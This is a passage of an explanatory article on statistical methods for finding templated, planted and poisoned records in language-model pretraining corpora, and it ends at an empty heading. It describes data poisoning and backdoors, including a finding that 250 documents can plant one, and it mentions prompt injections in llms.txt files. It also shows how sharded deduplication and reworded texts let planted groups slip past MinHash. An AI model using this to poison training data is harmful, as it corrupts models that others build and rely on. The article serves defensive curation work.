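# Detecting planted, templated or poisoned records in pretraining corpora

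## What fabricated, templated, planted and poisoned records are

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text or tables on which developers first train a machine-learning model, before they adapt it to a particular use. A language model learns from a text corpus to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Much of the material comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Some people invent measurements, some use programs to generate thousands of pages from one template, and occasionally someone publishes a page to change what a future model will learn. Corpora are too large for anyone to read, so researchers look for such material by running statistical tests on records. A record is one document in a text corpus, or one row or one whole table in a tabular corpus.

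### Corpora of text and tables

Many text corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, counted 100 snapshots at the time, totalling petabytes of data. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl of 7 to 20 August 2026 alone holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed.

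Developers usually run a raw crawl through a curation pipeline of extraction, filtering and deduplication, and train on what remains. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb this way, keeping 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 crawl snapshots. Hugging Face, the company that released the corpus, says those tokens take up 44 terabytes of disk. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

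Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, is another open corpus that includes filtered Common Crawl data. *Olmix* (2026), a paper on mixing data sources, cites it under its 2024 title as a corpus of three trillion tokens. The institute trained its later models on more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the first training stage of Olmo 7B, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further pool, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, from which the developers sampled 100 billion tokens for a later stage. Older corpora are smaller but still too large to read in full. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, measured ten of them, including C4, a filtered web crawl of 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens.

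*TabLib* (Eggert, Huo and colleagues, 2023) is a counterpart for tables, with 627 million extracted from Common Crawl and from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and data. The tables take up 69 tebibytes and come with 867 billion tokens of context, such as file names and the text before and after each table. Only about 201 million of the tables have distinct content.

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, filtered TabLib down to T4, a set of about 4 million tables, 2.1 billion rows and 100 billion tokens. They discarded roughly 98% of the distinct tables; the raw collection was full of system logs, software documentation and call sheets with personal details. They then trained an existing language model further on T4, with each row written out as text in the style of "The date is 2015-03-22. The precipitation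 is 1.0." Each row became a very short document with one value for the model to predict.

GitTables is smaller, with one million tables from comma-separated files on GitHub. Hulsebos, Demiralp and Groth (2021), in *GitTables*, report that its tables average 142 rows and 12 columns, compared with 11 rows and 4 columns in a large corpus of tables from web pages. The difference matters for detection because 11 rows provide little data for a test on the digits in a column.

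### Four kinds of record

A fabricated record is made up but presented as an observation of the world. Suppose the keeper of a weather station misses a day and later writes "14 March, 11.2 °C, 3 mm of rain" into the log. The row looks like its neighbours and may be close to the truth, but nobody took the reading. Text is not fabricated just because a model generated it. The 100 billion tokens that *Olmo 3* describes include 1.87 billion tokens of reasoning text under a heading that marks them as synthetic, and a worked exercise does not claim to report an observation.

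A templated record is a fixed pattern of text whose slots have been filled in, more often by a program than by a person. One record might read "Elmsworth is a town in Dunford County. It has 4,212 inhabitants." The next has the same two sentences with a different town, county and number. Templates are ordinary on the web. Penedo and colleagues mention templated pages, mirrors and aggregators as common sources of repeated content.

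A planted record is one that somebody put in a corpus on purpose, whether to do harm, mark ownership or test something. The makers of an exam for language models might add this line to every file: "Alder benchmark, do not train on this, 7f3c-91ab-d20e". Such a line is usually called a canary string. Corpus builders can search for it and drop any file that contains it. If a trained model can complete the string, the exam was probably in its training data.

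A poisoned record is a planted record meant to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a seed merchant might publish an accurate, well-written page on growing tomatoes that mentions his shop, so that models trained on it will recommend it. Much of the research concerns backdoors, a narrower case in which poisoned records teach a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular string or context triggers it. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, so a test may have to find a very small group of records.

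The four terms overlap because they describe different properties of a record. "Fabricated" refers to its truth, "templated" to its form, "planted" to how it got into the corpus, and "poisoned" to what the planter wants. Every poisoned record is planted by definition, but almost any other combination can occur. If a bot writes the Elmsworth article from census figures and puts it in an online encyclopedia, the article is templated but not fabricated. The canary string is planted but harmless. The tomato page is poisoned, though it follows no template and contains no false statement.

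Real corpora have such mixtures too. To protect people's privacy, Hulsebos and colleagues replaced the values in some columns of GitTables, such as names, addresses and birth dates, with fake ones generated by a program. About 0.3% of the columns hold such values. The curators put them there deliberately and they are benign, so a test for invented data could correctly flag them even though they pose no danger.

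A less clear case comes from Common Crawl, whose staff analysed 584,107 llms.txt files from the July 2026 crawl. Site owners use these files to describe their sites to language models. A plugin had produced two thirds of the files, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions aimed at any model that reads the page. Those few count as planted only if their writers meant them to reach a training corpus, which can't be determined from the files alone.

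Of the four properties, only templated form is visible in the record itself. To show that a record is fabricated, someone has to compare it with the world or with what the supposed observer actually did. Whether a record was planted or poisoned depends on what a person intended. A statistical test uses only the data, so it has to rely on form.

### How a test works

Every test in this field computes a statistic, a number for each record or group of records, and compares it with the values expected in clean data. The test flags a record if its value differs from the expected values by more than a set threshold. If T(x) is the statistic for record x and large values are suspicious, the test flags x when T(x) > t, where t is the cutoff. The expected values may come from theory, from a trusted reference corpus, or from the rest of the suspect corpus, assuming most of it is clean.

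In a simple test of this kind, Elazar and colleagues counted how many documents in a corpus had each exact length in characters. They expected the counts to form a smooth curve, since ordinary prose should not be much more likely to run to 1,503 characters than to 1,502 or 1,504. They treated a length as an outlier when it was significantly more common than the lengths next to it.

In C4, the outliers revealed clusters of templated pages. One cluster came from a site for looking up who owns a phone number, with a separate page for each number. C4 contained no exact duplicates, but a filter for exact duplicates cannot catch these pages because each has a different number. The pages are all the same length, since the rest of the text is fixed and phone numbers have a fixed number of digits. C4 also contained large collections of pages that shuffled the same keywords, probably to attract search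 engines.

The same test can also turn up misleading outliers. In the Pile, a corpus assembled from many sources, nearly 1% of the documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. These came from a known set of mathematics exercises, and whoever formatted the files had cut them to that length.

A test can flag a clean record, which is a false positive, or fail to flag a bad one, which is a miss. A stricter threshold for flagging generally means fewer false positives but more misses.

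### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Take a corpus of 1,000 records, of which 20 are bad and 980 innocent, and a test that flags 65 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of bad records that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent records that the test flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, 16 of 65, or about 25%. So even with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a person who checks the flagged records will find about three innocent ones for every bad one.

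Suppose the tester now tightens the threshold, and the test flags 10 of the bad records and 5 of the good ones. Recall falls to 50%, the false positive rate falls to about 0.5%, and precision rises to 67%. The better setting depends on what happens to flagged records. Wrongly flagging 5% of the good records may be tolerable if the pipeline simply deletes them, but probably not if a person has to read them.

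Precision also depends on how common bad records are, and for planted records this matters more than anything else. Write π for the share of bad records in the corpus, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

With π = 0.02, R = 0.8 and F = 0.05, precision is 25%, as in the table. If there were 2 bad records instead of 20, the same test's precision would drop to about 3%. In a corpus as large as C4, which has 365 million documents, even a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 365,000 clean documents. Recall and a false positive rate measured on a half-poisoned sample therefore give little indication of how the test would perform on a web crawl.

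Elazar and colleagues found the same dependence when they searched the ten corpora for phone numbers, which are much easier to recognise than poison. They matched character patterns, then checked 100 random matches per corpus by hand. In RedPajama, a large general corpus, 94 of the 100 were phone numbers, but in LAION-2B-en, which consists of image captions, only 7 were, so a precision figure from one corpus may be of little use for another.

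A hand check of this sort measures only precision. Measuring recall requires knowing which bad records the test missed, and nobody has a list of those for a wild corpus. So researchers usually insert their own records into a corpus they assume is clean and count how many the test finds. The recall they report applies to records like the ones they inserted, which may not resemble those an adversary would write.

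### The signals behind the tests

The statistics in use detect five kinds of irregularity. The most obvious is repetition. The same n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, may recur within one document, or the corpus may contain many near-duplicates, records that share most of their content without being identical. A related sign is low diversity, where a column or group of records contains suspiciously few distinct values. Diversity is commonly measured by entropy, which expresses in bits how evenly the values are spread and is low when a few of them dominate.

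Improbable text, such as gibberish, has high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts it poorly on average. Predictable prose has low perplexity. Other tests use embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent records, which place similar records close together. These tests look for records that are far from all the others or in an unusually tight cluster. Tables can also contain values that cannot all be correct, such as a hospital discharge dated the day before admission, or parts that do not add up to their total.

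All five signs indicate irregularity rather than intent, and each has innocent causes, often common ones. Eggert and colleagues attribute the heavy duplication in TabLib to people who copy whole GitHub repositories or reuse a popular data file in their own projects. A column of yes and no answers has low entropy because the question had only two answers. A language model trained mostly on news can score a list of spare parts like gibberish. The only page in a rare language may have an embedding far from all the others, and a clerk can swap two dates by mistake. The tomato page, however, may show none of the five signs, because it is fluent and true and repeats nothing.

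## Repetition inside a single document

A program can measure repetition in one document without comparing it to others, so the measures take little enough computation to run on a whole web crawl. Curators introduced them to remove junk, and many of the thresholds in use go back to Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) set limits on repeated text in the web pages they trained Gopher on. They had noticed that very repetitive pages tend to be uninformative, and they suspected that such pages were part of the reason language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves.

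### The measures

The simplest measure counts identical lines. If a document has L lines, and D of them also occur elsewhere in the document, then

duplicate line fraction = D / L.

The same formula works for paragraphs. A program can count every copy in D or only the copies after the first, so a page of ten lines in which one line occurs twice scores either 20% or 10%. A companion measure divides the characters in duplicated lines by all the characters in the document. Both measures are useful because they can give very different results. In computer code, for example, lines with only a closing bracket may be a third of a file's lines but hardly any of its characters.

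Phrases can repeat without filling a whole line, and n-grams pick these up. For short n-grams, the usual measure looks only at the most frequent one. If it occurs c times and is m characters long, in a document of N characters, then

top n-gram fraction = c × m / N.

For longer n-grams, the program marks every character in any n-gram that occurs more than once, then divides the number of marked characters by N. Each character counts only once, even if several repeated n-grams cover it.

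Two further measures use the counts of single words. A document with W words, V of them different, has a distinct-word ratio of V / W. Its word entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the W words taken by word i. Entropy is 0 if the document repeats a single word throughout, and log₂ W if no word occurs twice. Neither measure changes if someone shuffles the words. Both depend on length, however. A long text has to reuse words like "the" and "of", so its distinct-word ratio is lower than that of a short text by the same writer, while its entropy is usually higher. A fair comparison needs texts, or excerpts, of about the same length.

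The compression ratio is a file's size before compression divided by its size afterwards. A compressor such as gzip replaces a string that appeared recently with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio. The pointers can cover repeats of almost any length, so there is no need to choose an n-gram length n in advance. However, gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes and would miss two identical chapters at opposite ends of a book. The ratio also means little for very short texts, where the compressor's fixed overhead makes up much of the output.

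A tokenizer's compression rate, the average number of bytes per token, is a different quantity that depends on how well a fixed vocabulary fits the text. Rae and colleagues measured 4.41 bytes per token for C4 and 2.07 for GitHub code, but the lower rate doesn't mean that code repeats itself less.

### The Gopher rules

Rae and colleagues turned the line, paragraph and n-gram measures into thirteen rules and removed any page that broke one. The n-gram rules covered the most frequent n-gram for n from 2 to 4, and all duplicated n-grams for n from 5 to 10. They applied the rules only to their own web crawl, which supplied 48% of the training data, and not to their books, news, code or Wikipedia articles.

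The limits are still a common starting point. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares variants of them. One lowers the limit on duplicated paragraphs from 0.30 to 0.15, and another lowers the limits for the most frequent 2-, 3- and 4-grams to 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10.

Other curators have raised or lowered these limits. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, much of it from old newspapers and books. Each team removed any document that exceeded its limit in the table.

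| Measure | Rae and colleagues | Gienapp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines, share of lines | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Duplicated lines, share of characters | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Duplicated paragraphs, share of paragraphs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Duplicated paragraphs, share of characters | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Most frequent 2-gram | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Most frequent 3-gram | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Most frequent 4-gram | 0.16 | 0.13 |
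| Duplicated 5-grams | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Duplicated 6-grams | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Duplicated 7-grams | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Duplicated 8-grams | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Duplicated 9-grams | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Duplicated 10-grams | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Gienapp and colleagues describe their departures from the English values as small, which is true for lines and paragraphs. But their limits for duplicated n-grams are two and a half to four times as high as Gopher's, and their limit for the most frequent 2-gram is about a third of Gopher's. A document can therefore be acceptable in one corpus and too repetitive for the other.

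### A listing and a paragraph compared

Suppose a shop publishes this list of mugs:

> Birch is a stoneware mug that holds 250 millilitres and ships within two days.
> Cedar is a stoneware mug that holds 300 millilitres and ships within two days.
> Hazel is a stoneware mug that holds 350 millilitres and ships within two days.
> Maple is a stoneware mug that holds 400 millilitres and ships within two days.

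And suppose a potter writes this:

> A potter throws each mug on the wheel and leaves it to dry overnight. Next morning she trims the foot, attaches a handle and sets the piece aside for a week. The first firing hardens the clay. Glaze goes on afterwards, and a second, hotter firing turns that coat into glass, so coffee cannot soak through.

Each text has 56 words. The listing has 20 different ones: the 12 fixed words of the pattern, four names and four numbers. Its distinct-word ratio is 20/56, or 36%. The potter's text repeats only "the", "a", "and", "on" and "firing", so it has 45 different words, a ratio of 80%.

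For the entropy of the listing, the 12 fixed words each have a share of 4/56 and the other eight words a share of 1/56. So

H = 12 × (4/56) × log₂(56/4) + 8 × (1/56) × log₂ 56 = 3.26 + 0.83 = 4.09 bits.

The same calculation gives 5.30 bits for the potter's paragraph. The highest possible value for 56 words is log₂ 56, or 5.81.

The duplicated 5-gram share counts only letters and digits. Each sentence of the listing has 64 of these characters. The runs "is a stoneware mug that holds" and "millilitres and ships within two days" recur in every sentence and total 56 characters, so the duplicated share is 56/64, or 88%, far above both limits in the table. The share is 0% in the potter's paragraph, because no pair of neighbouring words recurs there.

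Several of the other Gopher rules would miss the listing. No two lines are identical, so the duplicate line fraction is zero. The longest recurring run has six words, so the rules for 7-grams and longer would not flag it. The listing would also pass Rae and colleagues' separate quality rules, which require, among other things, at least 50 words and at least two words from a short list of common ones such as "and" and "that".

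The result can also depend on whether a program counts characters or n-grams. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Gopher limits but calculates shares from numbers of n-grams instead of numbers of characters. By n-gram count, the most frequent 4-gram in the listing accounts for 4 of 53 4-grams, or 8%, and the listing passes that rule. By character count, the share is at least 23%, and the listing fails. The share of duplicated 5-grams falls from 88% by character count to 31% by n-gram count, which is still over the Gopher limit but under the German one.

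### Choosing the thresholds

Gienapp and colleagues set their thresholds by percentile. They calculated each measure over their own documents, after language filtering and formatting, and removed those below the 5th or above the 95th percentile, depending on the measure. They also looked briefly at what different cutoffs removed. A percentile threshold adapts to the language and the kind of text, but it removes about the same share of documents however much junk the corpus contains.

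Penedo and colleagues had already applied the original Gopher limits to FineWeb, and they looked for additional rules more systematically by comparing better and worse data. An earlier experiment had produced both from a 2013 crawl snapshot. After they removed every page that had a near-duplicate in later snapshots, the 10% that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed. It contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, and a model trained on it did worse. They used this remainder as the low-quality set, and the same snapshot with duplicates removed only within it as the high-quality set.

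They calculated more than 50 statistics for both sets and plotted two histograms of each statistic, one per set. Where the histograms differed clearly, they put a threshold at the edge of the region where low-quality documents were more common. For example, pages where fewer than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the low-quality set, so 12% became a candidate threshold. This gave them 16 candidate rules.

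To choose among these rules, they filtered a 2019 snapshot, trained models on 28 billion tokens of the result and compared benchmark scores. FineWeb kept three of the rules, only one of which concerns repetition. That rule limits the share of characters in duplicated lines, and it removed 12.47% of tokens. The main text gives the limit as 0.1, half the Gopher value, but the appendix gives 0.01 for what appears to be the same run.

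The n-gram rules did less well. A stricter limit on the most frequent 2- to 4-grams would have removed 56.71% of all tokens, and the resulting model scored 42.58%, slightly below the 42.78% for the duplicated-line rule.

A threshold that works for English may not suit another language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the pipeline to more than 1,000 languages, compares five ways of transferring the limits, using 207 trained models in nine test languages. For the repetition rules, the developers settled on keeping the same distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the English limit is t, and the measure has mean μ and standard deviation σ in English and μ′ and σ′ in the new language, the new limit is

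t′ = μ′ + σ′ (t − μ) / σ.

If English has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a limit of 0.20 is three standard deviations above the mean. The corresponding limit for a language with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06 is 0.26.

Both FineWeb projects chose their thresholds by how well the resulting models did on benchmarks. This method suits the goal of training a good model, but it doesn't measure recall or the false positive rate for planted records. A rule can raise the benchmark score by removing spam and still leave every poisoned page in place.

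### Innocent repetition

Some good writing breaks the rules. A villanelle, such as Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night", has 19 lines, including two refrains that each appear four times. If the program ignores punctuation, 8 of the poem's 19 lines (42%) also occur elsewhere in it. If it also counts only the copies after the first, the figure is 6 of 19 (32%). Both exceed the Gopher limit of 30%.

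Legal forms repeat phrases because varying the wording would invite disputes about whether the meaning had changed. A lease may use "the tenant shall not, without the written consent of the landlord" a dozen times. Twenty entries in a reference list may include the full name of the same conference, which is often more than ten words long. Code repeats its brackets, import lines and error checks. A table written out as text, in the style of the T4 corpus, repeats every column name in every row, so a whole table in one document looks much like the mug listing.

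Cleaning affected legal text unevenly in the German corpus. Filtering kept 99.91% of the documents in a large collection of court decisions, but only 55.31% of the documents and less than 1% of the tokens in the collection of federal statutes. These figures reflect the combined effect of the language, length and quality filters, so repetition may have had little to do with the loss. Still, a curator would want to read some of the missing statutes before trusting the thresholds.

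One remedy is to exempt whole sources, as Rae and colleagues did with code and books. That works when the curator knows where a document came from. In a web crawl, the poem, the lease and the mug listing are all web pages, and the curator can't use the measures to identify which of them a person would want to keep.

### Documents that say everything once

The opposite error is more serious for anyone looking for planted records. A document that states its content once, in normal prose, passes every measure in this family. The potter's paragraph would pass even if the same person had published 10,000 versions of it with different tools and materials, because each measure is calculated from a single document.

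The amount of repetition measured inside a document depends on where the document begins and ends. As one page, the mug listing has 88% of its characters in duplicated 5-grams. If the shop gives each mug its own page, with a few sentences about its history and care, the pattern occurs once per page and the figure can drop to zero. The shop has still published the same four sentences, but the repetition is now between documents. The phone-number pages that Elazar and colleagues found in C4 are a real example of templated text with one page per entry.

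Repetition between documents is also common outside the web. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports 1.9 million clusters of paragraphs duplicated within a single volume in a corpus of scanned books, but most of the duplicates the pipeline found were in different volumes. Finding those requires comparing documents with each other.

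## Near-copies and templates across documents

A web corpus has too many documents to compare every pair. The collection behind *Olmo 3* held 12.7 billion documents at one stage, which make about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Sorting or hashing the documents avoids most of these comparisons by placing similar ones side by side or in the same bucket. Developers use these methods mainly for deduplication, which shortens training and makes models less likely to memorise text. The methods can also reveal planted documents, provided somebody looks at the groups of similar documents before deleting them.

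### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never share one, so a program can find exact copies by hashing each document once and counting repeated numbers. Elazar and colleagues did this for their ten corpora. To check whether different texts had accidentally received the same number, they repeated the analysis with another random seed, and none of the more than 7 billion hashes had a different count.

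In the Pile, 139 million documents, over 60% of the total, had at least one exact copy, mostly because the builders deliberately included some sources several times. In RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, the share was about half. The most frequent duplicates included a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times in OSCAR, another web corpus. LAION-2B-en had a million captions that read "Front Cover", and RedPajama had 213,900 copies of a templated entry from a plant-name index.

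That audit dates from 2023, but raw crawls still contain many copies. For *Olmo 3*, exact deduplication removed 66% of the documents, which implies a starting pool of about 37 billion.

Changing one character changes the hash, so this method misses near-copies. It also misses a passage that two otherwise different documents share.

### Long shared passages

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used a suffix array to find shared passages. A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

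If a passage occurs twice, sorting puts the two suffixes that start with it next to each other. A program can join all documents into one string, build the suffix array and scan it once, comparing each suffix only with the next. This takes time proportional to the length of the corpus. The array needs 8 bytes per token, or about 1.2 terabytes for C4.

Lee and colleagues found that repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles. One 61-word passage about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in C4, although the builders of C4 had already removed duplicate paragraphs. When a model trained on the original C4 generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to 50-token passages copied from the training data. For a model trained on C4 with the repeated passages removed, the figure was 0.14%.

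The scan finds only repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, so it misses a template with a slot every 15 words, however many pages use it. A scan with a much lower minimum would find the template, but it would also find every common quotation, address and legal phrase.

### MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, finds documents that overlap heavily without sharing one long passage. A program first turns each document into the set of its distinct n-grams, usually called shingles in this context. FineWeb and Lee and colleagues both use n = 5. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is

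s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shingles in both documents divided by the number in either. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Next, the program applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps the smallest result for each document. The hash values behave like random numbers, so each shingle in the union of A and B is equally likely to have the smallest one. The two documents' minimums agree exactly when the shingle with the smallest value is in both, so the probability of agreement is s. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the resulting list of minimums is each document's signature.

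Comparing all pairs of signatures would still take too long. The program therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r hashes and puts two documents in the same bucket if they agree on all r hashes of a band. Sharing a bucket in any band counts as a match. A given band agrees with probability sʳ, and all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb, or 112 hash functions. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, or 9,000 hash functions, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web corpus, adopted their setting. The formula gives these match probabilities:

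| Similarity s | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.58 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both settings are meant to catch documents that are at least about 75% similar. The larger one has a sharper cutoff, but Penedo and colleagues chose the smaller one to save computation and storage.

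The last step is transitive clustering. If document A matches C and C matches B, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

### One template, 250 articles

Suppose the bot that wrote about Elmsworth produces articles of 60 words, with a one-word slot each for the town, the county and the population. A 60-word text has 56 five-word shingles. If the slots are well apart, each slot word is in five shingles, so 15 shingles contain a slot word and 41 contain only fixed wording. Two articles that differ in every slot share those 41 and have 15 each of their own:

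s = 41 / (41 + 15 + 15) = 41/71 ≈ 0.58.

The articles differ in only 3 of 60 words, but their similarity is well below 0.75 because each changed word alters five shingles. If the three changed words were adjacent, they would alter only seven shingles in total, and s would be 49/63, or 0.78.

At s = 0.58, FineWeb's MinHash setting matches a pair of articles only about 16% of the time. If the bot wrote two articles, it would probably miss the match. But if the bot wrote 250, all with different slot values, each would match about 40 others on average (249 × 0.16). Clustering then joins many articles that don't match directly, which makes the group visible.

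The 40 matches are an average, and some articles have none. All the articles use the same hash functions, and two articles can agree on a hash only if both minimums come from the fixed wording. An article's minimums come from the fixed wording on all eight hashes of a band with probability (41/56)⁸, or 8.3%. The chance that this happens in none of the 14 bands is (1 − 0.083)¹⁴, or about 30%. So around 75 articles match no others, and most of the other 175 should end up in one cluster.

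A cluster of 175 is a good result for finding templates but a poorer one for removing them, because the corpus keeps the 75 unmatched articles and one from the cluster. Running the same hash functions again would not find these 76 articles, but with new hash functions each would have about 12 expected matches. An auditor should therefore use different hash functions from those in the original pipeline.

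Articles in smaller groups also have fewer expected matches, only 1.4 each in a group of 10. With the 450-band setting, each article has about two expected matches even in the group of 250.

Free rewording reduces similarity much more than changing slot values does. Two descriptions of the same town, each written in the writer's own words, may share almost no five-word runs. At s = 0.1, the match probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the expected number of matches among the 31,125 pairs in a group of 250 such texts is 0.004. MinHash is therefore almost no help in detecting poisoned texts that share no wording.

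### Clusters in real corpora

Using their version of MinHash, Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews. They also required candidate pairs to have an edit similarity above 0.8, meaning that edits to fewer than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other. The two Elmsworth articles have an edit similarity of 0.95 and would pass this check, but with 450 bands few such pairs would become candidates.

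Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and differed only in names, dates and similar details. For example, one page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel, and another used nearly the same words to advertise flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. In the news corpora, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites.

Such innocent clusters make planted ones harder to find. C4 had 1.8 million clusters of two documents and 280 clusters of more than 5,000, the largest with 250,933. A planted group of 250 would not stand out by size, and an analyst who started with the largest clusters would read a great deal of advertising and boilerplate before reaching it. Ranking repeated phrases has the same drawback. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common 10-gram in C4 was a question mark repeated ten times, with 9 million occurrences.

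Finished corpora still contain near-duplicates, partly because developers deduplicate them in separate parts, or shards. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on the design of training sets, ran MinHash over several open corpora, each as a single pool. MinHash would have removed 45% of the documents in a reproduction of RefinedWeb that had been deduplicated in 16 shards, but none from the official RefinedWeb release.

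*Olmo 3* used 32 shards for MinHash, which removed 24% of the documents left after exact deduplication. If the 250 Elmsworth articles were spread at random over those shards, each shard would receive about eight, and an article's expected matches under FineWeb's setting would fall from 40 to about one. The *Olmo 3* pipeline also calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair, and any threshold above 0.58 would reject every pair of Elmsworth articles.

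Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl snapshot separately, so a page that recurs in many snapshots can remain once in each. They had tried deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, but this left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and the resulting model was worse. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. If they are right, curators who want a good model have a reason to keep small clusters, which could include planted ones.

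In a further experiment, close to a test for templates, they replaced every digit sequence with 0 before looking for repeated blocks of three lines, so that blocks that differed only in their numbers counted as copies. This removed 80.9% of the remaining tokens and again produced a worse model. The rule was too aggressive for curation, but an analyst could use it to list candidates without removing them.

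Checking a small sample can't replace searching the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurred 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, nearly every document looked unique. A 1% sample would contain only two or three of the 250 Elmsworth articles.

Deduplication also destroys evidence of copying. If a pipeline keeps one document from a cluster of 175, a later auditor finds an ordinary-looking article, with nothing in the text to show that 174 near-copies existed. The pipeline doesn't flag the cluster either, because removing duplicates is routine. If one of the copies had been altered, a random choice might keep that one. A curator could preserve the evidence with little effort by recording each cluster's size, source sites and crawl dates before deleting anything.

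### Copyright traps

Some people plant repeated text for a legitimate reason. A copyright trap is a made-up sequence that a rights holder inserts many times into their own documents. If someone trains a model on those documents, the model should assign the sequence a higher probability than similar sequences that were not in its training data. The rights holder can use the difference as evidence of copying.

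Deduplicating whole documents does not interfere with traps, according to *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). This is expected with MinHash, because two 1,000-word articles that have only a 50-word passage in common share 46 of 1,946 shingles, so s is 0.02 and a match is practically impossible. The same would apply to any other short passage planted in otherwise different documents.

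A suffix array finds exact repeats of this kind, and removing them would weaken or destroy the trap. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* argues that developers rarely deduplicate at this level because it takes a lot of compute and can harm performance. But the more recent *Olmo 3* included such a step to remove repeated boilerplate.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies are similar but not identical. Models can also memorise a sequence from inexact copies, and the paper argues that these traps would survive even the removal of repeated passages. According to the paper, however, an informed developer could target the traps specifically. It also does not test the effect of many quality filters.

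### Recovering the template

MinHash can show that a group of documents is similar without identifying the pattern they share. Software engineers have a similar problem with server logs, where a program writes millions of lines such as "Connection from 10.0.0.7 closed after 31 seconds". A log parser recovers the pattern "Connection from * closed after * seconds". A simple parser groups lines with the same number of words and the same opening. It then compares the words at each position, keeps those that are constant and replaces the rest with a wildcard.

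Computing the entropy of the values at each position across the records makes this test numerical. In the 250 Elmsworth articles, the entropy is 0 at each of the 57 fixed positions and log₂ 250, or 7.97 bits, in the town slot, where every value is different. If the bot used ten counties equally often, the entropy in the county slot would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Independently written texts would vary at nearly every position, so a long run of zeros interrupted by a few high values is a clear sign of a template.

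The values in the slots may also help show where the records came from. Real counties contain different numbers of towns, so a real list should name some counties more often than others. If all the counties appeared about equally often, that would suggest a program picked them at random, although some real lists are balanced by design.

Comparing texts position by position fails when one has a one-word town name and another has a two-word name, because every later word in the second text moves one place to the right. A better parser first aligns the texts, allowing for insertions and deletions. Alignment is slow, so it is best used only on groups that a faster method has already found. Log parsing also works best when a program wrote every line, whereas web pages mix templates with ordinary prose and may combine several templates.

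### Repeated sentence structure

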